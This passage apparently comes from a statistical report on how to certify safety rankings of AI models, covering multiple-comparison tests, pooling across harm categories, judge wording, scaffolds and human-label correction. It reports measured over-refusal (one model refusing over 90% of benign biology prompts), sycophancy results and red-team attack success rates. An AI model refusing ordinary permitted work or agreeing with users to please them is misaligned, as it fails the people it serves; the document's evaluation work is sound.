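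The models could not be ranked within a category. Six models form 15 pairs, and comparing that many pairs with the exact test requires at least ten discordant scenarios, but each category has only seven scenarios.

### Merging categories

If new prompts are too expensive, an institute can merge categories. Zeng and colleagues' 314 categories are the lowest level of a hierarchy, with 45, 16 and 4 broader groups at the levels above. The next table shows what each level could support if an analyst wanted to know which model is safer in every pair of the 22 models, in every category. The table is for the most favourable case, in which the safer model never fails a prompt that the other model passes.

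| Categories | Prompts per category | Originals per category | Discordant items needed | Smallest gap, prompts independent | Smallest gap, one item per original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 314 | 18 | 6 | 22 | impossible | impossible |
| 45 | 127 | 42 | 19 | 15 points | 45 points |
| 16 | 356 | 119 | 18 | 5 points | 15 points |
| 4 | 1,424 | 475 | 16 | 1.1 points | 3.4 points |

In an average category at the finest level, the exact test could not rank two models even if one refused every prompt and the other complied with every prompt. With 45 categories, it could separate the models with the highest and lowest overall refusal rates (89% and 15%), but not models with similar rates. The last column treats all versions of an original prompt as one observation, which is too pessimistic if a model often responds to them differently.

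However, merging categories changes what the ranking measures. Zeng and colleagues found that, within the category of suicide and self-injury, models generally refused fewer requests about cutting than about suicide or eating disorders. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better at refusing requests for medical advice than for legal advice, although both belong to one broader category. A certificate for the merged category would hide these differences, and the weight of each harm would depend on the mix of prompts. Merging is reasonable when a reader cares about the broader group rather than one particular harm, provided that the institute fixes the groups before seeing the results.

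### How safety papers handle multiple comparisons

Recent safety papers correct for multiple comparisons, but usually for fewer claims than readers might draw from their tables. Young compared guardrail models with McNemar's test on all 1,445 prompts and corrected for all 45 pairs. The best model, Qwen3Guard-8B, was significantly more accurate than each of the others. This supports ranking it first for overall accuracy on this mix of prompts, but not in any of the 21 individual categories. Cartagena and Teixeira corrected their comparisons of system prompts and labelled their per-category results exploratory.

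Contreras compared the models' average scores over the ten categories. An analysis of variance, which tests whether any of the averages differ, gave p = 0.04. After Tukey's correction, no two models differed significantly, although the best averaged 86.2% safe responses and the worst 52.4%. Contreras attributes this to the small number of categories, but the choice of test also affects the result.

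The test treated each model's ten category scores as unrelated observations. Average safety ranged from 24% for privacy and impersonation to 96% for misinformation, and the test counted all of that variation as noise. Because every model was scored on the same ten categories, an analyst can remove the differences in category difficulty before comparing models, just as subtracting two models' outcomes on the same prompt removes the effect of that prompt's difficulty.

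Based on the published statistics, removing the category differences would raise the F statistic for differences between models from 1.68 to about 6.4. The gap needed for significance under Tukey's correction would fall from about 41 percentage points to about 21, so the 34-point gap between the best and worst models would become significant. This result would apply to average safety across categories like these ten.

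In the category of sexually explicit content, which kept 23 prompts, the published rates alone are enough to separate the highest-scoring model (100%) from the lowest (8.7%). The top model never failed, so all 21 failures of the bottom model are discordant prompts in the top model's favour. The full table of 20 models in ten categories has 1,900 pairwise comparisons. After correction for all of them, the exact test needs 17 discordant prompts if they all favour the same model. The order of these two models would therefore survive the correction, if the prompts are independent.

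Rankings of the categories themselves need the same care. In Cartagena and Teixeira's table, models on average avoided forbidden actions less often in infrastructure than in pharmaceuticals (21% against 33%), but GPT-5.2 avoided them more often in infrastructure (38% against 16%). This contradicts their statement that no model reverses the order of difficulty among their categories.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* is more careful. Besides the public test with six models, it covers 1,250 conversations in which human annotators rated the severity of each prompt and response. The response was more severe than the prompt in 17 cases for sexual content, 16 for violence, 13 for hate and 6 for self-harm. The paper concludes that the intervals overlap too much to rank the categories by how often this happens.

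The intervals overlap, which is not a proper test of a difference, but a paired test also finds no significant difference between sexual content and self-harm after correcting for multiple comparisons. If no conversation became more severe in both categories, the exact test gives p = 0.035. That would count as a difference if it were the only comparison, but with six pairs of categories, Bonferroni's correction requires p below 0.0083. The result would change only if at least four conversations became more severe in both categories.

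The paper ranks sexual content above the other three categories for how often a response to a harmful prompt was also harmful, but it does not rank those three against each other. When a prompt was already harmful, the response stayed harmful in 24.9% of cases for sexual content and in 7.3% to 11.3% for the other categories. The paper specified the three comparisons with sexual content in advance and widened each interval to 98.33%, so that all three hold jointly at 95%. Every interval excludes zero, and the closest comparison, with self-harm, has a lower limit of 2.8 percentage points.

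The paper compared the six models in the public test using exact paired tests with Holm's correction. Grok-4 gave harmful responses more often than each of the other five, with adjusted p-values of at most 0.0046. If the correction covers all 15 pairs, this supports certifying that Grok-4 is the least safe of the six on prompts like these, as judged by the automated grader.

Single categories have much less data. Only 22 of the 600 prompts were harmful in the self-harm category, and the six models together gave three responses to them that were harmful in the same category. Any two models therefore have at most three discordant prompts among those 22, so all six models remain unresolved for every K from one to five.

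## Whether safety categories are alike enough to share information

When a category yields few failures, the natural remedy is to borrow information from the other categories. Li and colleagues do this in their pooled fit through the low-rank assumption. The assumption would hold for safety if a general readiness to refuse determined how each model compares with other models on weapons, fraud and self-harm. A model's record on fraud would then be evidence about its rank on self-harm.

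Some categories can still be harder than others, as the privacy and impersonation category was in Contreras's tests. A weakness that every model shares cancels out in the gaps between their scores. Sharing information across categories causes problems when one model does much worse in a category than its results elsewhere would predict, while its rivals do not.

### Factor analyses of safety scores

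The best evidence for pooling is in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* by Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026). They tested 16 models at up to four randomness settings each, for a total of 61 configurations, on 3,150 prompts covering 18 kinds of harm in ten languages. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables behind correlated results, and found a first factor 7.37 times as strong as the second. They conclude that models refuse different harms mainly through one shared mechanism.

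That ratio probably overstates how alike the categories are. Configurations of the same model behave almost identically, so the effective sample size is closer to 16 than to 61. Some Grok configurations were unsafe on up to 28% of prompts, while no other family exceeded 12%, so the first factor may mostly reflect the difference between Grok and the other families.

On a second dataset the ratio was 3.31, just above the cutoff of 3 that Zhang and colleagues had set. Noise could explain the drop, because they ran each prompt only once. When they simulated data with a single true factor, the first component captured 24% of the variance with one response per prompt and 73% with ten.

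The configurations also disagreed about which harms are hardest. Their agreement on the order of the 18 categories was 0.46, where 1 means identical orderings. Fraud's rank spanned ten places across the middle half of the configurations.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, found less support for pooling. They analysed 81 AI models on 398 HarmBench prompts in seven harm domains and compared how well factor models predicted held-out responses. The best single-factor model had a prediction error (log-loss) of 0.322, compared with 0.255 for a model with one factor per domain. A three-factor model did almost as well, at 0.258, but its factors followed the form of the request: direct, embedded in a longer text, or asking for copyrighted material. AI models could therefore rank differently in two categories with similar harms if the categories had different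 mixes of these forms.

Copyright was the clearest outlier. Models' ability in copyright correlated with their ability in other domains at 0.34 to 0.64, whereas the other domains generally correlated with each other at about 0.65 to 0.85. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training, which has little to do with recognising a harmful request. Without copyright, two factors still did better than one, but their advantage became small (0.278 against 0.293).

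In the widest study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared 134 models on eight whole benchmarks rather than on harm categories. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but their criteria for choosing the number of factors gave different results, and they regard only "at least two" as robust.

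Some of these relationships suit pooling. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively with a test of whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, and a low-rank table can represent this by giving that test a negative weight. Truthfulness, however, had a correlation of only 0.01 with refusal strictness, so refusal data don't help estimate it.

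The evidence is even weaker for AI agents. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that the first component explained 48.7% of the variance across agent-safety and capability tests. When the analysis used ranks, that share fell to 40.8%, and no factor was retained after comparison with random data. The component also grouped two of the safety measures with the capability tests, so it may reflect general ability.

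Some of the correlation between categories may come from a shared judge or prompt style. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* found only four of ten categories in which scores for the same harm on different benchmarks agreed better than scores for different harms on one benchmark.

### One strong factor does not make a table low-rank

The theory for pooled votes requires a few factors to reproduce the table exactly. High correlations don't guarantee this. If ten categories all correlate with one another at 0.75, near the middle of the HarmBench range, the first factor explains 77.5% of the variance and each of the other nine explains 2.5%. Three factors therefore explain 82.5%. The rest consists of strengths and weaknesses specific to each category, so adding a few more factors wouldn't capture it. In this example, a model's typical departure from its general level is half as large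 as the spread between models.

An overall measure of fit can also miss a serious exception. Three factors held 94% of the energy in the Arena data. In a table of 30 models and ten categories, the remaining 6% could contain about seven isolated exceptions, each twice the typical size of a score. These exceptions matter because safety tests are often meant to find the model that behaves unusually, and a factor analysis describes only how models usually behave.

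Differences between models can vary by safety category. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), attacks on cybersecurity prompts succeeded 9.24% of the time against one model and 0.28% and 1.17% of the time against two others. The relative difference was much smaller in child safety. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a study of Chinese-language prompts, found that the order of the models changed from one risk category to another.

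### What the fit does to a weakness in one category

Suppose people vote on which of two responses is safer, and three factors describe all the scores except one. Model $m$ scores lower in category $t$ than the factors predict. With unlimited votes, the pooled fit converges to the low-rank table that best matches the truth. To first order, it keeps only the part of a change $H$ that survives this projection, which Li and colleagues use in their estimator:

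$$P_{\mathbb T}(H)=P_U H R+(I-P_U)HP_V.$$

$P_U$ keeps the patterns across categories that the factors already contain, $P_V$ does the same for patterns across models, and $R$ subtracts each category's average. If $H$ has a single 1, at category $t$ and model $m$, the same entry of the result is

$$u\left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)+(1-u)v.$$

Here $d$ is the number of models, and $u$ and $v$ are the leverages of the category and the model, meaning their squared weights in the factors. The fit can respond by changing the model's factor values, which also moves that model's scores in other categories, or by changing the category's weights, which also moves other models' scores. The two terms correspond to these two responses.

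With ten categories, 30 models and $r$ factors, the average leverages are $r/10$ and $r/30$. The fit therefore keeps about 13% of the exception with one factor and 36% with three. The gaps between this model and the others, which determine the ranks, keep 13% and 37% of it on average. The 37% is the number of free parameters in the three-factor model, 108, divided by the 290 in the separate fits.

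With one factor and equal category weights, a weakness of 1 in one category lowers the model's fitted score by 0.13 in that category and by 0.09 in each of the other nine. The model therefore looks nearly normal in the category where it fails, and slightly worse than it should in the others.

If the model is evenly matched with a rival in other categories, a weakness of 1 means that it truly wins 27% of votes in that category. The fitted scores imply 41% with three factors and 47% with one. The one-step correction doesn't recover the difference, because its weights permit only low-rank changes. The interval doesn't widen either, because the average squared residual with three factors is 0.22, slightly below the 0.24 expected if the fitted probability were right.

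Sharing information across categories can produce a false certificate. At the vote counts in the Arena data, the standard error of the estimated gap between two evenly matched models is about 0.12 when each category is fitted separately and about 0.07 with the three-factor fit. Suppose a model leads its rival by 0.8 according to the shared factors but has a weakness of 1 in self-harm, so that it is actually 0.2 behind in that category. The pooled estimate puts it about 0.43 ahead. That is nearly six standard errors, which exceeds even the critical value of 4.39 for the full table.

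These figures rely on three approximations: that votes are spread evenly over categories and pairs, that every vote carries the same information, and that the exception is small compared with the weakest shared factor. A large enough exception would become a factor itself, replacing the weakest one, so the fit would keep most of the exception.

The second approximation is poor for unsafe rates, which an analyst would normally convert to log-odds before pooling. On that scale, a prompt carries about 4.6 times as much information at an unsafe rate of 10% as at 2%. The fit would therefore shrink an isolated weakness less than the formula suggests, and an isolated strength more.

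### More factors, tests of fit and withheld certificates

Using more factors preserves more of an exception, but it gives up the variance reduction from pooling at the same rate. Under the same approximations, the share of an exception that remains in the gaps equals the variance of the pooled estimate divided by the variance of the separate one.

| Factors | Share of an isolated exception kept in the gaps | Gain from pooling, as a multiple of the data |
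|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 3 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 59% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 77% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 100% | 1.0 |

The gains depend on the chosen number of factors being correct. No choice in the table both gives a large gain and preserves most of an isolated weakness.

A better reply is to test the assumption for each gap with what econometricians call a Hausman test, which compares the separate and pooled estimates. If pooling is sound, the two differ only by sampling error, and the variance of their difference is the separate estimate's variance minus the pooled estimate's. With three factors and a standard error of 0.12 for the separate estimate, the difference has a standard error of about 0.095. If a gap is an exception to the pooled pattern, the difference shifts by 63% of the exception's size.

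With the full-table critical value of 4.39 as its threshold, this test detects an exception of about 0.67 half the time. But an exception of 0.51 can produce a false certificate half the time if it only just reverses the order of two models. Exceptions between these sizes are therefore likely to pass the test and still cause errors. With a threshold of 1.96, the test detects an exception of 0.30 half the time and catches most of those between 0.51 and 0.67. About 5% of sound gaps then fail the test, but these false alarms only withhold certificates.

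An institute could publish both the pooled and separate estimates and withhold any certificate that depends on a gap where they disagree by this standard. It could also mark the certificates that appear only with pooling, as Gemini's did in the "analytical" category of the Arena data. Those certificates depend most on the low-rank assumption, and when data are sparse the test has little power to detect that the assumption is wrong. It would be safer to issue a certificate only when the separate fit also supports it, but pooling would then add no certificates.

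The analyst can also widen the pooled intervals to allow for exceptions up to a stated size. In the example, allowing for an exception of 0.33, which lowers a 50% chance of winning to 42%, makes the pooled interval as wide as the separate one. Pooling is therefore worthwhile only if the analyst can justify a tighter limit or has much less data than in the example. The HarmBench correlations give little support for a tight limit.

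Responses to individual prompts offer a further check. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's pattern of passes and failures is given its general ability. They instructed each model to be as cautious as possible only in its weakest harm category. The statistic flagged 28 of 31 such runs on 196 HarmBench prompts, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. A table of 30 ordinary models would therefore have about three false alarms, which is manageable if a flag leads to more testing. However, the experiment made models safer in one category, so it doesn't directly show how often the statistic would detect a natural weakness.

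### Models that never fail and models tested on different suites

The theory also requires bounded scores. Fitting each category separately cannot give a bounded score to a model that wins every vote or never fails a prompt in a category. Near-perfect records are common. On three of the four refusal datasets in the HELM Safety leaderboard, Stewart and colleagues found average pass rates of 92 to 94%, with almost every model passing almost every prompt.

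A pooled fit can still produce a finite score because the model's failures in other categories determine its factor values, so the score mostly reflects those categories. Prior distributions also keep estimates finite, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed them for stability. They picked the 25 AdvBench prompts that best separated the models in one half of the sample, then re-estimated those prompts on the other half. Without priors, the prompts retained only 28% of their estimated power to separate models, compared with 68% with priors. An estimate that uses priors may be reasonable, but a certificate based on it depends partly on the analyst's choice of prior.

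Coverage is not near-uniform when developers test their models on different suites. Even in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which set out to run every model on the same prompts, only 134 of 192 models had a valid score on every retained prompt. If one category has a tenth as many votes as the others, a three-factor fit keeps about 14% of an isolated exception in that category, instead of 37%. If a model has no results in a category, the fit keeps none of the exception but can still produce a score.

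*LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) extends the table with dimensions such as language or user group and addresses uneven sampling. Its method gives more weight to comparisons that the platform rarely collects and rescales the votes so that close and lopsided contests have comparable influence. It targets score gaps and win probabilities instead of ranks. Reweighting can correct for rare comparisons but not for ones that never occur, and the method still assumes that the extended table has low rank, with factors spread over many categories and models.

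Extra dimensions make isolated exceptions harder to preserve. A table of 30 AI models, ten categories and ten languages has 2,900 free scores, while a statistical model with three factors in each dimension has 147 free parameters. By the same calculation, the fit would keep only about 5% of a weakness confined to one AI model, one category and one language.

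## Experiments that change the judge, the benchmark or the test conditions

The multiplier bootstrap simulates how an estimated gap would vary if someone repeated the study with new prompts. It holds everything else fixed, including the judge, the judge's instructions, the software around the model and the definition of an unsafe response. Its intervals allow for sampling error, the difference between the measured rate and the rate that the same procedure would give with unlimited prompts. They don't allow for measurement error, the difference between that unlimited-prompt rate and the rate of responses that are actually unsafe. Five experiments varied conditions that are normally fixed in a safety table.

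### Rewording the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 HarmBench requests. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assessed every response under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 used the same definition of harm but differed in their wording, in whether the judge assessed a response claim by claim or as a whole, and in whether they gave the judge an expert persona.

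DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the instructions. Changing only the surface wording moved it by up to 20.1 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate never moved by more than 2.1 points.

The order of the models was more stable than their rates, because stricter wording usually raised several rates together. The mean Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.89, where 1 means identical order, so on average fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models was ordered differently under two sets of instructions. The top-K set also depends on the instructions, as the published rates show.

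| K | Most common set of K safest models | Instructions that give another set or a tie at the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiniMax M2 | 1 of 12 |
| 2 | MiniMax M2, GPT-4.1 | 1 of 12 |
| 3 | the same two and Kimi K2.5 | 1 of 12 |
| 4 | the same three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 12 |
| 5 | all except DeepSeek V3 | none |

Zhang also resampled the requests and checked whether each pair of models changed order between any two sets of instructions. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed order in 83.6% of resamples, and Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet in 67.9%. These percentages are high partly because a single disagreement among the 12 rankings counts as a reversal. Most reversals involved middle-ranked models, but GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 also changed order in 51.5% of resamples, so first place was less certain than it appears in the table.

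Copyright requests were by far the most sensitive to the judge's wording, with a swing of 39.6 points. The other categories moved by 5.4 points or less. Certificates for copyright therefore depend much more on that wording than those for other categories such as cybercrime.

In a supplementary test, Zhang divided the instructions among three judge models, and the mean correlation fell to 0.74. This design changes the wording and the judge together, so it can't separate their effects. Neither test includes human labels, so Zhang's results measure disagreement between judges and don't show which judge is most accurate.

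### Exchanging prompt sets and scorers

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* tested 13 open models with all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer from five benchmarks. A scorer here means a judge model together with its instructions, scale and threshold. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers assessed that same response.

Changing the scorer produced a median standard deviation of 15.5 points in a model's unsafe rate, compared with 9.9 points for changing the prompts. The scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, so this is weak evidence that scorers generally matter more than prompts. Both effects are large compared with the gaps between models near the top of many safety tables.

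The study then dropped the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, which rates nearly every response unsafe, and ranked the models under the remaining 20 combinations. The six most stable models had rank standard deviations of at most 0.78. Seven models in the middle had standard deviations of 1.30 to 2.57, and one of them, fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine places. Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest.

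The size of the problem depends on the type of harm. For each type, the study compared the average correlation between model rankings for that harm on different benchmarks with the average correlation between rankings for that harm and for other harms on the same benchmark.

| Category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
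| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Malware | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

With 13 models, the small differences in the first three rows mean little, but those in the last three are much larger. A model's privacy rank on one benchmark resembles its rank for other harms on that benchmark more than its privacy rank on other benchmarks. This may be partly because benchmarks use the same label for different requests. A privacy certificate should therefore apply only to a named benchmark, not to privacy in general.

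### Random seeds and temperature

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

Between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the label of a single response matched the most common label for that prompt 92.5% of the time.

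Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, so these figures don't imply an error of 7.5 points in a model's unsafe rate. The prompt bootstrap already covers this randomness, because if each model answers each prompt once, the variation between verdicts includes both the choice of prompt and chance variation in the response. Larsen's results matter more for claims about individual prompts, or about users who ask the same question repeatedly.

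Temperature is different because every response in a study may share the same setting. Llama's label varied between seeds on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and on 23.6% at temperature 1. It was the second most consistent of the four models at temperature 0 and the least consistent at temperature 1. Larsen's results by temperature measure each model's consistency rather than its refusal rate, so they don't show whether safety ranks change too.

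Some of the variation came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 prompts at temperature 0, but for nine of those prompts the judge did not give all five the same label.

### Scaffolds and answer formats

Companies often run a model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools or requests a second opinion. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct use of six models with three scaffolds on four benchmarks, using 60,112 responses. Two scaffolds lowered average measured safety by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, divides a question into sub-questions, has the model answer them separately and combines the answers. It lowered average measured safety by 7.3 points.

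Averages don't show what happened to the ranking. Five models received the following scores on 500 questions that test whether a model resists agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

| Model | Resisted, direct use | Resisted, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% |

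If the models' answers are uncorrelated, Bonferroni's correction for all ten pairs sets the critical value at 2.81. Under direct use, Opus is then certified as being in the top two, but no model is certified as the best. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 leads every rival by at least 4.0 standard errors and is certified as the best, while Opus could rank anywhere from second to fifth. Both results can be correct because a model used directly and the same model used with map-reduce are different systems.

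The decline under map-reduce may partly reflect the test itself, because the scaffold usually removed the multiple-choice options from the sub-questions. On two other benchmarks, restoring the options recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4.

Gringras also compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 70 of the questions about agreeing with users. GPT-5.2 came first in the multiple-choice version (57.1% against 42.1% for Opus), but Opus came first in the open-ended one (75.0% against 60.0%). The two versions also used different scoring methods. Some of the reversal may be chance, because the comparison used only 70 questions and Opus led GPT-5.2 on the full set of multiple-choice questions.

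### Refusing more and discriminating better

A ranking also depends on what counts as safe. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 biology prompts, arranged in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group describe the same research task, but one has a benign target, one a borderline target and one a dual-use target. Dual-use targets include toxins and dangerous pathogens.

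Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate, 94.6%, but it also refused 91.5% of the benign prompts. Weidener and colleagues therefore calculated Youden's J, which here is the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. Kimi scores 0.038, close to the 0 a model would get by refusing everything. Grok 4.20, which ranks seventh by refusal rate, has the highest J at 0.787. A second version of J replaces the dual-use prompts with 15 requests that any well-aligned model should refuse.

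| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal rate | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 |
| J with dual-use prompts | Grok 4.20 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| J with clearly harmful requests | Grok 4.20 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Nemotron 3 Super |

No model is in the top three by all three criteria. More data wouldn't settle which ranking is right, because the criteria measure different things. J gives equal weight to refusing a legitimate request and helping with a dangerous one, which a biosecurity regulator might reject. J's dual-use prompts also describe legitimate research, so some refusals that raise a model's J may be mistakes.

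Grok's lead over Sonnet on the first version of J could also be due to sampling error. If the models' refusals are uncorrelated, the lead is at most about 2.7 standard errors, but it would have to be more than 3.6 to be statistically significant in a comparison of all 171 pairs of models.

### Where the top-K boundary falls

The ranks that changed most in these experiments often decide top-K certificates. In the crossed study of 13 models, the seven unstable models had average ranks between 3.5 and 8.1, counting from the safest, so the boundary for any K from four to seven falls among them. In Zhang's experiment, the judge's wording affected K = 4 most because GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had similar rates.

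Rankings at the extremes are stable partly because a model in first place can only move down, and because the crossed study included models with their refusals deliberately removed, which naturally ranked near the bottom. How close the rates are near a boundary matters more than where the boundary falls in the table. In the child-safety category described at the start, the six lowest rates lie between 1.2% and 3.0%, so a small change in the judge could alter the top three.

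### How more prompts can make a certificate confidently wrong

Suppose a fraction $r$ of a model's responses are truly unsafe. The judge detects a fraction $s$ of those and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the safe ones. With unlimited prompts, the measured unsafe rate is

$$q=s\,r+f\,(1-r).$$

If $s$ and $f$ are the same for two models, the measured gap is $(s-f)$ times the true gap, so the judge makes the gap look smaller but does not reverse the order as long as $s$ exceeds $f$. When *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) flipped judge labels at random in 1,000 simulations, the rankings kept a mean correlation of 0.933 to 0.975 with the original, which is consistent with this. The paper acknowledges that this result doesn't rule out systematic bias.

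The danger comes from errors that differ between models. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) points out that the bias in a comparison depends on the difference in signed error, and not on the judge's overall accuracy. For example, suppose model A is truly unsafe on 4% of prompts and model B on 5%. The judge catches 90% of unsafe responses from both. A explains its refusals at length, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of its safe responses, compared with 1% of B's. The measured rates are then

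$$q_A=0.9\times0.04+0.03\times0.96=6.48\%,$$

$$q_B=0.9\times0.05+0.01\times0.95=5.45\%.$$

The judge is about 97% accurate for A and 99% for B, but it makes B look 1.03 points safer when A is actually 1 point safer. More prompts only make this wrong result more certain. The table assumes that the measured failures of the two models are uncorrelated.

| Prompts | Standard error of the gap (points) | Chance of certifying B as safer, pointwise (1.96) | Chance of certifying B as safer, full table (4.39) |
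|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.50 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2,000 | 0.75 | 28% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 87% | 9% |
| 50,000 | 0.15 | over 99.9% | 99% |

The simultaneous correction delays the error but doesn't prevent it. The problem is worse when failures are rare, because nearly all responses are safe and a small difference between models' false alarm rates can exceed the true gap between their failure rates.

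Larsen's data show that judges can disagree by different amounts about different models. Two judges labelled the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For Llama, the first judge counted 83.1% as refusals and the second 79.3%. The combined totals imply rates of about 91% and 81% for Qwen. Switching from the first judge to the second shrinks Qwen's lead in refusal rate from almost eight points to about two.

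*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on knowledge questions, judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own family, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. A safety judge could similarly miss harm that its developer trained it to overlook, though the study didn't test this.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

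If people label a sample of responses, an analyst can estimate $s$ and $f$ and solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat r=\frac{\hat q-\hat f}{\hat s-\hat f}.$$

In the example, the correction recovers 4% and 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, with intervals that account for the uncertainty in $\hat s$ and $\hat f$.

Another version, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error directly:

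$$\hat r_m=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}J_{i,m}+\frac1n\sum_{i\in H}\left(Y_{i,m}-J_{i,m}\right).$$

$J_{i,m}$ is the judge's verdict on model $m$'s response to prompt $i$, and $Y_{i,m}$ is the human verdict. The judge scores $N$ prompts, and people also label the responses to a separate random sample $H$ of $n$ prompts. Both terms are averages, so the multiplier bootstrap can simulate their errors together.

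The correction removes a bias that the confidence interval didn't reflect, but it also reduces precision. With 10,000 judged prompts and human labels on 1,000 others, the standard error of the gap between A and B rises from 0.33 to 0.76 points. This makes the interval more than twice as wide, so it probably won't show which model ranks higher.

A 50% chance of certifying the order in the full table would require about 9,000 human labels per model if the judge could score unlimited prompts, and about 16,600 without a judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) cites a proof that judge verdicts can reduce the labels needed by at most a factor of $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between judge and human verdicts. That limit is 1.9 for A and 3.7 for B. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a large reduction in labels when most responses are safe, because a judge that called every response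 safe would also be highly accurate.

Each model needs its own human labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparisons are more fragile than single-model estimates because a correction may fit one model better than another. A new version of a model can also write differently enough to change the judge's error rates. Certificates by category would also require human labels within each category.

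Human labels also contain mistakes. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that an analyst who treats them as the truth is measuring the judge's agreement with the annotators rather than its accuracy. If the annotators' error rates are known and their errors are independent of the judge's, the analyst can correct for those errors, but the intervals become even wider.

### Resampling judges and benchmarks

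An institute can also treat judges as a source of sampling error. The bootstrap then draws a multiplier for each set of judge instructions as well as for each prompt, and the certificate applies to an average over similar judges.

Allowing for the choice of judge instructions can widen the interval only slightly if the institute uses many judges. Across Zhang's 12 sets of instructions, GLM-5's harmful rate exceeded Claude Sonnet 4.6's by an average of 1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 400 requests, the sampling error is about 2.5 points if the models' failures are uncorrelated. If the institute uses only one set of instructions, allowing for that choice makes the interval about 40% wider. Averaging over all 12 reduces the increase to about 4% and requires more judge calls but no new model responses. The result still covers only instructions like these 12, and averaging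 can't remove an error that all the judges share.

Resampling benchmarks is much harder because there are so few. If an analyst bases the standard error on five benchmarks, the t distribution has only four degrees of freedom. The critical value for one gap rises from 1.96 to 2.78. With Bonferroni's correction for 4,350 gaps, it rises from 4.39 to about 27, so hardly any gap would be statistically significant.

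Gringras found similar uncertainty about average safety scores, estimating that 25% of the variation between models reflected differences that would persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The 95% interval ran from 0% to 88%, partly because the calculation included only five models and four benchmarks.

### Certifying only what holds under every configuration

The most cautious approach is to fix a list of configurations (judges, benchmarks and scaffolds) in advance and declare one model safer than another only if the data establish that order under every configuration. If the gaps are already tested with Bonferroni's correction, the number of configurations requires no further adjustment. A false claim is false in at least one configuration, and it would have to pass the test there, which the correction already makes unlikely.

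The interval for the gap between two models now effectively runs from the lowest limit in any configuration to the highest limit in any configuration. For GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pointwise intervals together cover −7 to 13 points, about twice the width of a typical single interval. More requests would shrink the sampling error in each interval but not the differences between judges.

Using Zhang's rates with K = 3, and again assuming uncorrelated failures, we can certify under one of the strictest sets of instructions that MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1 are in the top three and that DeepSeek V3 is not. If the order of each pair of models must hold under all 12 sets, we can certify only that DeepSeek V3 is outside the top three.

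The list of configurations needs care because one uninformative scorer, such as the one from ForbiddenQuestions, would block almost every certificate, and 12 nearly identical judges would provide little protection. Scaffolds belong on the list only if the certificate is meant to cover them. A company that uses a model in one scaffold would learn more from testing that configuration than from a certificate that has to hold in every configuration on the list.
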